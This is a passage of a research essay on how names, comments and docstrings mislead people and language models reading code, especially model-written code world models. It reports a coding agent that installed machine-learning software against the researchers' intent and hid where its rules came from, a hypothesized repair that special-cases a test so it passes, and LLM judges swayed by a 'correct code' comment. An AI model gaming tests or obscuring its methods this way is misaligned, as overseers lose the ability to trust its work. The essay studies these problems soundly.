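People often learn about a test from its name or from a label such as "verified", and both can mislead too. Bai and Xiong's contact solvers counted as verified while they still rotated the block about the wrong point. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) call a program verified if it runs safely, keeps certain declared conditions true and passes a set of trial runs. They state that this doesn't establish that the rules are right. When a small model with three billion parameters wrote the programs, the check accepted every one, although none handled all the branches of the rules correctly.

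Schwoebel and colleagues also show that matching recorded play can be weak evidence that environment code is correct. They stored 10,000 transitions from a simulated software project and predicted each new step by looking up the most similar stored one. This lookup table contains no rules, yet it reproduced all eight 20-step runs perfectly. It got only 30% of the answers right on questions chosen to cover each branch of the rules.

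The names of individual checks can also overstate what the checks test. In *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote physics simulations for 168 scenes. Software scored the numbers each simulation produced, and a vision model separately scored the video. The researchers wrote the physical checks and did not show them to the models.

In one scene, a soft ball should hit a wall, flatten and spring back. GPT-5.6 Sol's ball barely moved, yet it received a fairly high physical score. One of the checks was `linear_momentum_impulse_balance`, which sounds like a test of the collision. It compares the change in momentum with the total effect of the forces over time:

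Δp = Σ F Δt.

If the ball hardly moves and hardly any force acts on it, both sides of the equation are close to zero, so it holds. The check doesn't test whether a collision took place. A reader who saw only the check's name and a good score would probably conclude that the simulation handled the impact well.

GPT-5.6 Sol's simulation of a wind turbine got a perfect physical score even though the rotor, which should have started spinning, barely responded. It passed even the checks named for angular momentum and for the forces between air and rotor. In a scene with an arch made of loose blocks, one simulation kept the arch standing and another let it collapse. Their physical scores were nearly identical because no check tested whether the arch stood.

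The vision model caught all three problems, and the benchmark's final score averages the two kinds of evidence. But video can miss problems too. In a scene with cloth falling onto a sharp edge, two simulations looked about equally good, but the numbers showed that the cloth passed through the obstacle in one of them.

Some of the physical checks also depend on names inside the simulation. `nonpenetrating_contact` checks for overlapping objects by reading the distance between them from a field called `contact_signed_distance`, which the simulation under test fills in itself. A simulation that calculated this distance wrongly could therefore pass while its objects overlapped, because the check doesn't verify that the field contains what its name describes.

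## How people and models are misled when they read the code

When no test covers a situation, someone has to read the code to find out what it will do. Researchers have measured how well people and language models do this and how much names and comments influence them. The experiments tested readers directly, but used short functions and programming exercises rather than code world models, so they are only indirect evidence about environment code.

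### Names that did worse than letters

Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to explain what six Java methods from widely used libraries did, without running the code. The researchers replaced every method's name with `xxx`, so the variable names were the main verbal clue. For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others first saw the letters a, b, c and so on instead, explained the method as well as they could, and then saw the original names in two stages.

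In three of the six methods, the original names clearly helped. One of these methods finds the earliest match for any of several search terms. Developers who had the names understood it in 2 to 7 minutes, while those who started with letters in place of the names took 12.5 to 22 minutes.

For two other methods, the result was the opposite. One takes a text and two more strings, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and swaps single characters. Given "hello", "hl" and "jp", it turns every h into a j and every l into a p, and returns "jeppo". Two of the four developers who saw the original names thought that it replaces one piece of text with another, which would leave "hello" unchanged. Everyone who first saw letters in place of the names got it right. The names are accurate, since both strings hold characters to swap, but like `blocked` in `push`, they suggested a more familiar operation than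 the one in the code.

The other method shortens a text by cutting out its middle. It has a variable called `targetSting` (the misspelling is in the library), which sounds like text but holds a number. One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes, and another answered wrongly. The developers who started with letters in place of the names took about as long, and all succeeded.

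*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes names so misleading that they were worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet, but the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Developers who began with letters saw the real names later, and they needed only the first batch of those to understand the character-swapping method. They may have done better because they had studied the code before any words could suggest an answer. The groups were also tiny, and Avidan and Feitelson ran no significance test on the character-swapping method because half of one group had answered wrongly. However, they hadn't chosen the methods for their bad names and noticed the problem only after seeing the results.

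Accurate names save time and also help people understand code correctly. One of the six methods reverses part of a list, up to but not including an end position. The code subtracts 1 from the end position, but nobody who first saw the method with letters in place of names noticed that this position was excluded until the name `endIndexExclusive` appeared. One developer said, "I saw the -1 but did not treat it right". In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, a web experiment with 88 Java developers, descriptive names helped people find a mistake in a program's logic about 14% faster than shorter, less descriptive ones. They made no difference to finding syntax errors, which takes no understanding of what the program does. Programmers thus have good reason to trust names, which also leads them to trust wrong ones.

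### Checking a claim against a function

A docstring is a claim about what a function does. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check such claims when a language model writes them as assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a condition is false. In the study, 86 Python programmers each saw ten short functions and judged whether an assertion about each function's result was correct. They could assume that the functions themselves were correct.

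The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. The odds of a right answer were almost three times as high when the assertion was correct. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the values two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion rebuilt this result from the first list without removing repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], while the assertion expects [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the mistake. Like the docstring of `push`, the assertion includes all the right elements, and it fails only for inputs that a reader has to think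 of.

Most of the assertions came with a comment in plain English. Comments that described the assertion exactly did not make people significantly more accurate than no comment. The harmful comments were those that left out a condition in the assertion. With these, the odds of a right answer were 42% lower than with exact comments, and people were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). The evidence for the loss in accuracy is only moderate, since the p-value was 0.037 and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

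Comments that were plainly wrong, or that described more than the assertion checked, had no significant effect. This is somewhat reassuring about `push`, whose docstring describes a wall check that the code doesn't make. The header "forward kinematics" in Bai and Xiong's Reacher programs is more like the incomplete comments, because it didn't mention the elbow's limit.

Another ten programmers talked through their reasoning on five functions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the docstring or comment first and then looked at the code to confirm it. In seven, they started with the code. A misleading docstring is most likely to mislead people who read it first, because they already have an answer in mind when they reach the code.

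Comments also affect whether people use code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript exercise and then showed them a solution by GPT-4, with or without comments. The programmers could revise their own code or use as much of GPT-4's as they liked. Software then measured how similar their final code was to GPT-4's, ignoring comments. Programmers who saw comments ended up with code closer to GPT-4's, by 0.336 on a combined similarity score (p = 0.027), which is probably about a third of a standard deviation. The effect did not depend on how experienced the programmers were.

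Every solution in that experiment was correct, so adopting one was sensible and nobody was misled. GPT-4 also wrote the commented and uncommented versions from different prompts, so the code may have differed in more than its comments. The result is still a reason for caution, because the amount of commenting gives almost no indication of whether a model's code works (see the section on where comments come from).

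### Models that answer by the names

The next reader of environment code is often a language model, because repair loops put the old program back into the prompt. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely too much on names, a tendency they call "lexical superstition". They consistently renamed the local identifiers in functions from a public collection, which left the functions' behavior unchanged. The new names were neutral in one version, such as `func0` and `var1`, and came from an unrelated function in another.

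In the clearest test, the model saw a function whose misleading names came from another function. It was given a description of each function and had to pick the one that fitted the code it saw. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Names from the other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
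| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the four models did practically as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so they could work from the code itself. With misleading names, the same models picked the wrong description about a quarter of the time.

The names also changed what models wrote. In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that computes the average distance of values from their mean. The first line, which was already written, computes the mean. The model finished the function correctly with the original or neutral names. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, it wrote code that counts even and odd numbers and subtracts one count from the other. Across all such tasks, misleading names cut the four models' success rates by 17% to 34% relative to their original values.

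When Shen and colleagues changed one name at a time, function names mattered more than argument or local variable names. In code world models, the main function names usually come from the researchers' template, as in the work of Lehrach and colleagues. A repair can therefore completely change what `get_legal_actions` does but can't rename it.

The team told the models that names might have been altered, showed them examples, or had them rename everything neutrally before summarizing a function. Several summaries improved, but none of these prompts brought the models back to their performance on the original code. Training smaller models on code with neutral names also helped, but made their results on normal code somewhat worse.

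In another test, misleading names changed the models' accuracy by less than three percentage points in either direction. The models had to give the type of a variable, such as number or list, in 317 cases where nearby code was enough to determine the answer. The program that solved Reacher resembles these cases, since the cosines next to `arm.x` show that it holds an angle. A call to `_is_consistent_with_history` in the Wordle program is different, because the code that shows the name is misleading is elsewhere.

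### The same code for students and models

Someone who reads a transition function has to work out what it returns for a given input. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared people and models on that task, using answers that an earlier study had collected from 50 computer science students. The functions had fewer than 15 lines and came in several versions, including one with meaningless names and one with plausible but misleading names. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the students and for the two models that did well enough to compare with them.

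| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Least experienced students | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

Both models lost 10 to 12 points to misleading names and almost nothing to meaningless ones. The students as a group lost little with either kind. The most experienced students scored 15 points higher with misleading names, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that these students reason from the structure of the code. That may explain why misleading names didn't hurt them, but it doesn't readily explain why the names would help, so part of the gain is probably chance. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between experience and accuracy, which is another reason not to assume that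 experts won't be misled.

Le and colleagues also tested whether misleading names make models confidently wrong, measuring confidence by the probability a model assigned to the words of its own answer. Over 50 tasks, misleading names raised the confidence of wrong answers in 24 and lowered it in 26, so there was no general shift. Confident errors were most common where the new names were far in meaning from the old ones and the model was also unusually unsure of identifiers as it wrote. They made up 10% of answers in that group (8 of 80), compared with 5% (10 of 202) where neither condition held. These small counts are weak evidence that the combination is especially risky. Accuracy was 21% in the first group and 32% in the second.

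### Judges that believe the comment

Some systems use a language model to judge whether a program is correct without running it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave such judges 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions to programming problems in each of five languages, then added comments that had no effect on the code. One comment was "correct code", and others described the program's purpose wrongly. The table gives the percentage of Python programs each judge accepted.

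| Judge | Correct program, no comment | Correct, "correct code" | Correct, false description | Incorrect program, no comment | Incorrect, "correct code" | Incorrect, false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 92.2 | 60.5 | 36.9 | 49.0 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 88.1 | 68.8 | 36.5 | 48.2 | 23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 | 82.8 | 48.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 | 83.3 | 24.5 | 16.5 | 41.9 | 7.0 |

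A two-word comment made every judge accept more incorrect programs. False descriptions instead made the judges reject more programs, including many correct ones, probably because the judges were also given the task and a comment about a different task suggested that the solution was wrong.

Misleading text in a code world model is often a correct description of the task above code that doesn't follow it. For example, the docstring of `push` matches the rules of Sokoban, but the code does not. A judge that compares the docstring with the rules will find no error, so the docstring may act more like "correct code" than like a false description. This is a guess, because Moon and colleagues did not test correct descriptions above incorrect code.

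When the judge wrote test cases before its verdict, false descriptions influenced it less, but the method was less effective against the comment "correct code". With this method, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 30.3% of the incorrect Python programs when they had no comment and 37.0% when they had one.

Text outside the program can also sway judges. In *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), the judge chose between two pieces of code while the researchers varied only the wording of the prompt. A distracting remark lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit tests from 77% to 63%. Most systems that write code world models choose programs by running them, which protects them from this problem in the behavior the tests cover.

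The percentages in the tables should not be applied to current models, because the models tested are old or small. Those tested by Shen and colleagues date from 2024 or earlier, those in the comparison with students have at most eight billion parameters, and much stronger models have since replaced Moon and colleagues' judges. But a larger model is not always harder to mislead. In Moon and colleagues' results, GPT-4o was more easily swayed by false descriptions than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

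### From short functions to simulators

The habit of reading names and comments first probably carries over to environment code, because it does not depend on what the program is for. Readers probably also have trouble noticing conditions that fail only for certain inputs, and environment code consists largely of such conditions.

Readers probably rely more on names and comments when the code is longer. The functions in these experiments fit on a screen, and a determined reader could trace every line. The Montezuma's Revenge model by Piriyakulkij and colleagues is far longer, so at any given time readers will know most of it only from the names of functions they haven't opened.

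Shen and colleagues also took their misleading names from unrelated functions, which can produce absurd combinations that an attentive reader might notice. Misleading names in code world models tend to be nearly right, like `plus_collected` for a counter of key turns. The most similar name in the human experiments is `searchChars`, which fooled half of the people who saw it. Nearly right names could mislead models more or less often than the results above suggest.

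Unlike the developers in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment, people who read a simulator can run it. For example, they can push a box against a wall and see what happens. They often know the game too, which helps when the docstring is wrong about the rules. But knowing the game can hurt when the docstring is right and the code is wrong, because the docstring matches what they already know.

There is also some evidence that people can work with a whole program written by a model. In a 2025 study, two engineers could trace and edit a rule-based text generator that a language model had written, mostly within five minutes per change. A code world model also consists of explicit rules, so this result supports the readability that Tang and colleagues claim for their programs. But the engineers were asked for particular changes, so they knew what to look for. The study doesn't show that they would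 have noticed if a comment described a rule that the code lacked.

### How a false docstring could survive a repair

A failed test ought to expose a misleading docstring, since it shows a case in which the code does something else. The reading habits above suggest how the docstring could survive anyway. What follows is a hypothesis, illustrated with `push`:

1. The recordings include a push into the wall at cell 4, and the program fails the test on that move. The model receives the program and the mismatch.
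2. The model reads that a box moves ahead "unless a wall blocks it", sees a variable called `blocked`, and assumes that the wall rule is already there.
3. It looks for the fault elsewhere, perhaps in the code that calls `push`.
4. It adds a correction there, and the test passes.

The correction could look like this constructed example:

```python
new_agent, new_box = push(agent, box, wall, d)
if new_box == 4:    # end of the corridor
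    new_agent, new_box = agent, box
```

If the wall is at cell 4 in every recording, the program now reproduces all of them. But if the wall is moved to cell 9, the program blocks the box from cell 4, which is free, and still lets it move into the wall. The docstring has not changed, and anyone who reads it now also sees a perfect test score.

There is some evidence for each step. Programmers mostly read the docstring first, and GPT-3.5-turbo continued a function according to its name even though the code contradicted that name. The closest case from a code world model is Aguilar Martín's trial with Claude Sonnet, in which the model left faulty code unchanged because it matched the written rules. That case differs because the rules were incomplete and the code did follow them.

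There are also good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A failed test gives the exact input and expected output, so the model can trace the case line by line, which is easy because `push` is short. Shen and colleagues found that names had little effect when nearby code determined the answer. The docstring might even help, because it states the rule that the code lacks. A model that compares the two would find the fault faster than one with no docstring.

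An experiment could decide between these possibilities. Researchers could make three versions of each faulty program: one with a docstring that states the correct rule, one with a docstring that describes what the code actually does, and one with no docstring. A model would repair every version using the same failed transitions, and the researchers would test the repaired programs on layouts that were not in the recordings. If the hypothesis is right, the programs whose docstrings stated the correct rule should do worst on the new layouts. Those programs should do best if models use the docstring as a specification.

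## Whether readability belongs to the program or to the writer's style

Environment code written by a language model usually looks clear, with full-word names and a comment every few lines. Researchers who build code world models count this as an advantage over neural networks. The clarity may come from the program's structure or from its names and comments, but only clear structure helps a reader check what the program does.

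### Structure or wording

According to one view, code is readable because of its structure. A well-written transition function consists of short functions that list their inputs at the top, so a reader can see what each result depends on. Anyone can run a single rule, change it and see what happens. A neural network with a million weights offers nothing similar, and naming the weights would not help. In a well-structured program, a wrong name may do little harm. In the program that solved Reacher, for example, a reader can tell from the cosines that `arm.x` is an angle, despite its name.

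But code doesn't automatically have such a structure. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network also counts as a program, written in a language for adding layers and nodes. The argument therefore applies only to programs that are short enough to follow and whose parts make sense separately.

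On the other view, code seems clear to readers mostly because its wording is fluent. The line `blocked = (target == wall)` sounds right even if `target` is the wrong cell. A language model can write such lines as easily in wrong code as in right code, and Pan and colleagues found that models comment in much the same way on problems they solve and problems they fail. If this view is correct, a reader who calls a program clear is mostly judging the writing and may be unable to predict what the program does.

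The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when the words change and the behavior stays the same.

### Three ways to change the words

In a renaming test, readers see the same program with different surface text and say what it returns for given inputs. One version replaces all the names with neutral placeholders such as `a` and `b`. Another keeps the names but removes the comments and docstrings. A third swaps names, calling the variable for the box `wall` and the variable for the wall `box`, so the program still reads much like the original but its names are false.

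| Version | If readers predict as well as before | If readers predict worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | The structure was enough | The names told readers something they did not get from the code |
| No comments | Readers did not need the comments | Readers relied on the comments |
| Swapped names | Readers traced the code | Readers followed the words |

If readers predict what the program does better with neutral names or without comments, the original words were probably misleading them. Asking readers how clear the program seems would also help. Those who find the swapped version as clear as the original, but predict it worse, must be judging clarity by the wording.

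With neutral names and no docstring, `push` looks like this:

```python
def f(a, b, c, d):
    e = a + d
    g = (e == c)
    if g:
        return a, b
    if b == e:
        b = b + d
    return e, b
```

The code compares `c` only with `e`. The line that changes `b` doesn't use `c`, so `b` can end up equal to `c`. The missing check beyond the box is as easy to see as it was in the original, and the docstring that described such a check is gone. A reader who works through `f(2, 3, 4, 1)` will get 3 and 4, which is what the function returns.

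But that reader can't tell that 3 and 4 is a mistake, because nothing in `f` shows that `b` and `c` must differ. The reader would have to know that `b` is a box, that `c` is a wall, and that boxes can't enter walls, which the original names and docstring explained. Neutral names may therefore help a reader predict what the function does while making it harder to judge whether the function is right. An auditor could avoid this problem by reading the neutral version alongside the rules of the game.

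If only the docstring is removed, the names `box`, `wall` and `blocked` remain, and a reader who knows Sokoban will probably supply the missing rule from memory. Swapping the names `box` and `wall` gives a function in which the agent pushes walls and boxes block it. With the agent at 2, the "wall" at 3 and the "box" at 4, a reader who relies on the names will expect the agent to stop, but the code moves the "wall" onto the "box". Most people would notice something odd in such a short function, but a swap in a long program would be easier to miss.

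### Programs without their names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tried several kinds of renaming on two collections of Python programs. ClassEval contains classes for practical tasks, with variable names of about eight characters at the median. LiveCodeBench contains contest problems, whose solutions mostly use names of about two characters. Four models summarized the programs, and GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100.

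| Programs (grade with original names / after renaming) | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole class | 87.3 / 58.7 | 87.2 / 72.1 | 87.7 / 76.7 | 86.2 / 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single functions | 65.9 / 44.6 | 55.9 / 49.6 | 56.2 / 51.9 | 56.0 / 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 / 70.1 | 87.7 / 82.1 | 83.6 / 78.4 | 77.5 / 78.2 |

One of the ClassEval programs implements Minesweeper, so it is close to environment code. GPT-4o recognized the game from names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, and described how a player wins. After the renaming, it described line by line how the code updates a grid and adds to neighboring cells, but never identified the game.

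A summary like that can describe the behavior correctly and still get a low grade because it misses the purpose. The drop on ClassEval therefore shows that the names conveyed much of the purpose, not that the models misunderstood the code. On the contest programs, the models could usually recognize the algorithm from its structure. They described one function as turning a text into a palindrome whatever its variables were called.

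Someone who checks a world model needs to know what the code returns. Le, Pham and colleagues tested whether language models could predict this before and after renaming, using 37 of the more complex ClassEval programs and 96 programs from LiveCodeBench. Renaming doesn't change the right answer, so a model that relied only on the code's structure should have scored the same on both versions. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct on LiveCodeBench.

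| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Near-identical strings | Words from another field | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Every kind of renaming lowered every score. False names did less harm than hard-to-distinguish strings for all four models, and less harm than neutral names for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from the difficulty of keeping strange names apart, which is unrelated to what the original names meant. On ClassEval, neutral names lowered three of the models' scores by between 4.5 and 6.4 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 2.3, but ClassEval has only 37 programs, so each one accounts for 2.7 points.

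Le, Pham and colleagues attribute much of the drop to memorization. They think familiar names prompt models to recall code and outputs from the training data. To test this, they had GPT-4o generate new inputs with different correct outputs, then counted how often a model gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with the original names, five with names replaced by near-identical strings and two with names replaced by false ones. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were nine, five and three. This is good evidence that memorization plays some part. But DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on these programs and still lost 7.5 points with the near-identical strings, so this kind of memorization can't explain the whole drop.

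The result of a renaming test also depends on the question. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026), neutral names hardly affected three of four models when they chose between two descriptions of a function, but lowered the same three models' scores by 5 to 9 points when they had to judge whether a single description fitted. In nearly all the errors, the models rejected a correct description, so the neutral names seem to have made them more cautious rather than caused them to misread the code.

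Shen and colleagues also hid the names of functions that a snippet calls but doesn't define. Accuracy fell by a further 2 to 4 points compared with a control that had a similar extra block of code. This suggests that names matter more when the reader can't see the code behind them, which is often the case in a long simulator.

People may depend more on structure than on names. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, collected the student answers that Le and colleagues later compared with those of models. Renaming variables alone lowered the students' accuracy by only about two percentage points. Scrambling the order of the code without changing its behavior lowered it by 6.3 points, and doing both lowered it by 9.4.

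These averages combine very different results for the two languages. With neutral names, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 52.5% in Python but fell from 43.3% to 21.3% in JavaScript. Each figure is based on about 50 to 70 answers about ten functions, so chance may account for some of the difference. The "original" versions already had the neutral function name `myFunct`, so the study doesn't measure how much a descriptive function name helps. Response times are more informative. With misleading names, correct answers typically took longer than wrong ones in both languages, as one would expect if students avoided being misled by tracing the code.

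### Separating the causes of a drop

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) examines why scores fall after renaming. The study used TLA+, a language engineers use to specify a system's starting states and the steps that may change it. Models wrote specifications from English descriptions, once with the original names in the description and once with random ones. The share of correct specifications fell from 28% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 7% for GPT-5.

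Most of this drop came from the grading. The checking software looks up properties by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description left out at least one name the software required. A model might guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but it can't guess `Octvcq`. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the specifications by behavior alone, the drop shrank to about 3 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and to zero for GPT-5.

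They also fine-tuned two copies each of a Qwen and a Gemma model on different halves of the tasks, so they knew which tasks each copy had been trained on. On tasks left out of a copy's fine-tuning, renaming still lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points and Gemma's by 1.3. The models' original training data may have included some of these specifications, but the result suggests that unfamiliar names modestly reduce performance even without memorization.

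No one seems to have published a renaming test on code world models. Bisharat and colleagues' experiment is probably the closest, because a TLA+ specification also defines what can happen next. But it measured how well models write rather than how well an auditor can read what they write. A test on code world models would also need to avoid the same grading problem, for example by renaming dictionary keys such as `board` in the unit tests too.

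### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

In 2023, Bashir and colleagues proposed measuring readability by having one language model explain a program and another rebuild it from the explanation. They called the result the LINT score, short for "LLM-based interpretability". Their programs were mostly *policies*, which choose an agent's moves, but the method would also work for a transition function. For a set Π of n programs, the score is

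LINT(Π, B) = (1/n) Σ B(π, Lᵣ(Lₑ(π, G, C), G)), summed over the programs π in Π.

Here Lₑ is the explainer, Lᵣ is the model that rebuilds the program, and G is a description of the programming language. B compares the two programs and is 1 if they behave identically. The constraints C require the explainer to write for someone who doesn't program and not to go through the code line by line. Without them, the explainer could dictate the code. A third model rejects explanations that contain programming jargon. GPT-4 served as all three models. Bashir and colleagues rebuilt each program five times from one explanation and kept the best result.

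If the explainer relies on a misleading name, its explanation will describe behavior that the code doesn't have, and the rebuilt program will behave differently from the original. For `push`, an explainer that relied on the docstring would write that a wall stops the box. The rebuilt program would then follow the rules of Sokoban, match `push` on three of the four moves in the opening example's table, and score 0.75. An explainer that traced the code would write that a box can enter a wall, and the score could reach 1.

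Guzmán Lorenzo found that wrong but plausible names survive when a model reconstructs code, which gives some reason to expect an explainer to trust such words. But how much the score falls depends on which situations B covers. If B used recordings of random play, where the faulty push is rare, the two programs would agree almost everywhere and the score would hardly fall. LINT would then miss the fault, just as the acceptance test does.

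In their first experiment, Bashir and colleagues compared ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting a list, computing factorials and playing tic-tac-toe, with ten programs for the same tasks that had won prizes in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, where people compete to write unreadable code. The rebuilt versions of all ten ordinary programs worked on every input, for a score of 1.0. None of the contest programs could be rebuilt, so they scored 0.0.

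This comparison can't separate the effect of names from the effect of structure, because the prize-winning programs differ from the ordinary ones in both. For listing subsets, the ordinary program has variables such as `sbset` and decides for each item whether to include it. The prize-winning program has variables called `O` and `Q`, calls its own main function repeatedly, and marks items by flipping a bit in their first character. To test names alone, Bashir and colleagues would have had to rename the variables in the ordinary program and leave the rest unchanged.

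In a second experiment, Bashir and colleagues kept the names and changed the structure. They took 20 programs that a search algorithm had produced for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals 94.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 86.6% after the researchers added ten lines that had no effect on play, and to 73.2% with 23 such lines, no better than the 73.3% from picking another of the 20 programs at random. For ten Java policies written by people, agreement fell from 98% to 92% with 38 such lines and to 85% with 71.

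This supports the view that structure matters, since the original names stayed in place throughout. However, the useless lines look like real instructions, so they may have misled the explainer into describing them as part of the strategy.

Another limit Bashir and colleagues mention is that a language model may know things the intended readers don't. A score of 1 means GPT-4 could pass the program on to itself. They still regard studies with people as the best way to measure readability.

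### Accurate shorthand and readable rules

GPT-6 Astra's models of games are accurate but don't look readable to an outsider. While it plays ARC-AGI-3, it can keep notes from one step to the next, and ARC Prize has published some of them. One begins `L8: hub q2 (8↓)`, which records the level and how far a part has turned. A plan reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the colors of two mechanisms. Other notes are easier to read, such as `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`.

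The model scored 62.7% with only these notes as its memory and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. With that reasoning preserved and at maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Its best results therefore relied partly on reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

The notes are not programs, and ARC Prize did not test whether people can follow them. Someone who learned the notation might find it easier to check than prose, because it states lengths and positions exactly. In a separate setup that let Astra write code, it gave its files conventional names. For a maze game with guards, it wrote `maze_solver.py`, `combat_solver.py` and `patrol_solver.py`, along with `sync_state.py`, which compared its predictions with what happened. A model that writes terse notes for its own use can evidently still use ordinary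 names in its code.

Rules can also be easy to read without showing how they were produced. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, asked coding agents to write short lists of if/then rules in Python that predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan. They wanted the agents to find the rules by examining examples and testing ideas. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using OpenAI's Sol model installed existing machine-learning software instead. In one run on the loan data, it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's branches into if/then rules.

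The finished program contained only ordinary comparisons, with nothing to show where they had come from. Kumar and colleagues discovered their origin from logs of what the agents had downloaded, and they conclude that "readable rules alone do not reveal how they were found". When they explicitly banned the shortcut, Sol's average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%, so the rules found with it had been more accurate. But a reader can't tell a threshold that software fitted to 250 examples from one that somebody chose for a reason, and may invent a reason for the fitted one. Readers could make the same mistake with the fitted constants in Bai and Xiong's physics programs.

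Kumar and colleagues also tested how renaming affects the model that writes the rules. They replaced the names of the datasets, features, categories and classes with codes such as `a01` and had a Gemini model write rules from the coded data. Its error, averaged over eight datasets, rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. With the original names, the model had evidently used the meanings of words like "education" and "occupation" to choose better rules. Meaningful names in the input can therefore improve the program itself, which complicates the idea that names are only a matter of style.

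They judge the readability of the rules mainly by their number, noting that a typical set has 4.5 to 13.5 rules, few enough for a person to inspect. But even a short rule can have a misleading comment. One printed rule, also by a Gemini model, picks out people who earn more than $50,000 a year. Its comment reads "High education, married, and consistent work hours", but the code also requires an age of at least 30, a condition the model added in its last check against the data. Someone who read only the comment would wrongly expect the rule to cover a married 28-year-old with a degree and a 40-hour week.

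## Checking the words against the behavior

Someone can check the comment on the income rule without close reading by running the rule on a case that fits the comment, such as that of the 28-year-old. If the result doesn't match the comment, as happens here because the comment leaves out the minimum age, the mismatch reveals the problem. Software can do this for many comments at once if a language model turns each comment into tests, a method known as *document testing*.

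### Tests written from the comment

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) first measured how often generated comments are wrong. They chose 180 Java methods with long comments from open-source projects and had three models write a new comment for each method from its code. One researcher checked all 540 new comments against the code, the functions it calls and the original comments. At least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3.5's and about a fifth of GPT-4's contained a false statement.

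They sorted the errors in GPT-3.5's comments into four types:

| Error | Example | Can running the method expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intention | The comment allows every compression method on a list, but the developers support only four | Rarely |
| Reference to something that doesn't exist | The comment mentions a method `addOption`, which the relevant classes lack | Rarely |
| Wrong guess about code elsewhere | The comment promises that a returned object contains start and end positions, but it has no such fields | Often |
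| Misreading of the code itself | The comment promises an error for a non-positive input, but the code returns "not a number" | Often |

The two types that tests can often expose were also the more common ones.

Kang and colleagues then tried nine existing ways to find the inaccurate comments. Some compare a comment with the code, some measure how similar two texts are, and one uses GPT-3.5 to check whether the comment and code agree. On 141 comments with clear labels, none had a statistically significant relation to accuracy. A sample of that size could miss a weak relation, but a weak relation would be of little use to an auditor.

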